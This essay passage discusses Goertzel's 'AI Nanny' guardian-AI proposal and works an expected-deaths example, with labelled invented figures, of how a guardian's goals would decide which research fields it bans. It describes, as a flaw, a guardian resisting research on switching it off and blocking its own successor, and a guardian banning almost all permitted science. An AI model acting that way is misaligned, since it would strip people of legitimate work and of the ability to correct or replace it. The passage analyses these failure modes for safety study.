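An agency that had to judge a billion requests a day would depend heavily on AI itself. Ben Goertzel, who doubted that governments could enforce a ban on AGI, proposed a much larger role for AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His guardian AI would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back more powerful AI while people worked out how to build it well, and would hand over control to a more intelligent system within 200 years. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a Nanny that would hold back more powerful AI forever.

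He argued that regulators were too slow and that even Kurzweil's narrow restrictions would probably need a Nanny to enforce them. One of the Nanny's goals would be to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to achieve the others. Read literally, that goal covers far more than rival AI. Strong encryption would threaten the Nanny's surveillance, and research on how to switch it off might also threaten its goals. The Nanny would even have a reason to stop people from developing the more intelligent AI that it must one day hand control to.

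Goertzel included goals that would limit this. The Nanny would work to end disease and scarcity, so it would have a reason to protect medical research. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would listen to people who thought it had misunderstood its goals. The majority rule resembles legislative approval and has a similar weakness, since most people would object to a ban on medicine but few would object to a ban on an obscure branch of matrix theory.

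According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals reliably agree with human interests, in which case the Nanny would save little work. Goertzel had rejected a similar objection in his magazine article. He thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrote itself, which the Nanny would not do much. But he conceded that nobody could specify its goals exactly. He answered "Oops" when asked what would happen if people found a fatal flaw soon after switching it on.

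### What a guardian's instructions would ban

A small example shows how much depends on the exact goals, even for a guardian that never rewrites itself. Suppose its only instruction is to minimize expected deaths from rival superintelligence, where expected deaths are the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance that it happens. It judges that research in a certain field has a one-in-a-million chance of enabling a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people:

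8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

The guardian bans the field because doing so would prevent those deaths, and the instruction gives no weight to anything lost because of the ban. A field with a one-in-a-billion chance still carries eight expected deaths, so the guardian bans that too. Nobody can prove that the chance for a useful science is exactly zero, so this guardian would ban almost every field.

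The table uses invented figures for five fields to compare three ways to limit which fields the guardian bans. The fixed list includes only cheaper training methods. Under the probability floor, the guardian ignores any field with less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of enabling the catastrophe. Under the last rule, it bans a field only if the expected deaths exceed the lives the field would save.

| Field | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Fixed list | Probability floor | Lives weighed |
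|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training methods | 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 200,000 | banned | banned | banned |
| A new approach to AI | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 | allowed | banned | banned |
| Brain mapping | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 | allowed | allowed | banned |
| Matrix mathematics | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Chess programs | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 8 | 0 | allowed | allowed | banned |

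The fixed list is the most predictable for researchers, but it permits the new approach to AI, which carries 800,000 expected deaths, because nobody thought to include it. Letting the guardian add topics would close that gap but bring back the problem of the editor, and people might be unable to dismiss this one.

The probability floor covers the new approach and leaves most of science alone, but it ignores small dangers that add up. A thousand fields with a one-in-a-million chance each have a combined chance of about one in a thousand, the same as cheaper training methods, yet all thousand fields would be allowed. The result also depends on how the guardian divides up science. Brain mapping is allowed when judged on its own, but if the guardian treated all of neuroscience as one field with a 1-in-20,000 chance, it would ban brain mapping along with the rest.

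If the guardian weighs lives saved against expected deaths, it will allow matrix mathematics, because the field's uses in engineering and medicine save more lives than its risks are expected to take. It will still ban chess programs, because the rule doesn't count enjoyment. The rule also requires estimates that nobody can make. If the true chance for brain mapping were one in a million, its expected deaths would fall from 80,000 to 8,000, and the guardian should allow it. Counting a trillion possible future people would raise the expected loss from matrix mathematics to about a million lives. The guardian would then ban the field unless it counted future benefits as well.

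These figures assume that nothing else would prevent a discovery from leading to the catastrophe. If inspectors could stop 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous projects at the training stage, the chance that matrix mathematics leads to the catastrophe would fall to one in a billion, and its expected deaths to eight. Good control of large training runs therefore removes most of the reason to restrict basic science. A guardian or an agency that could not find those runs would have the strongest reason to ban the mathematics behind them.
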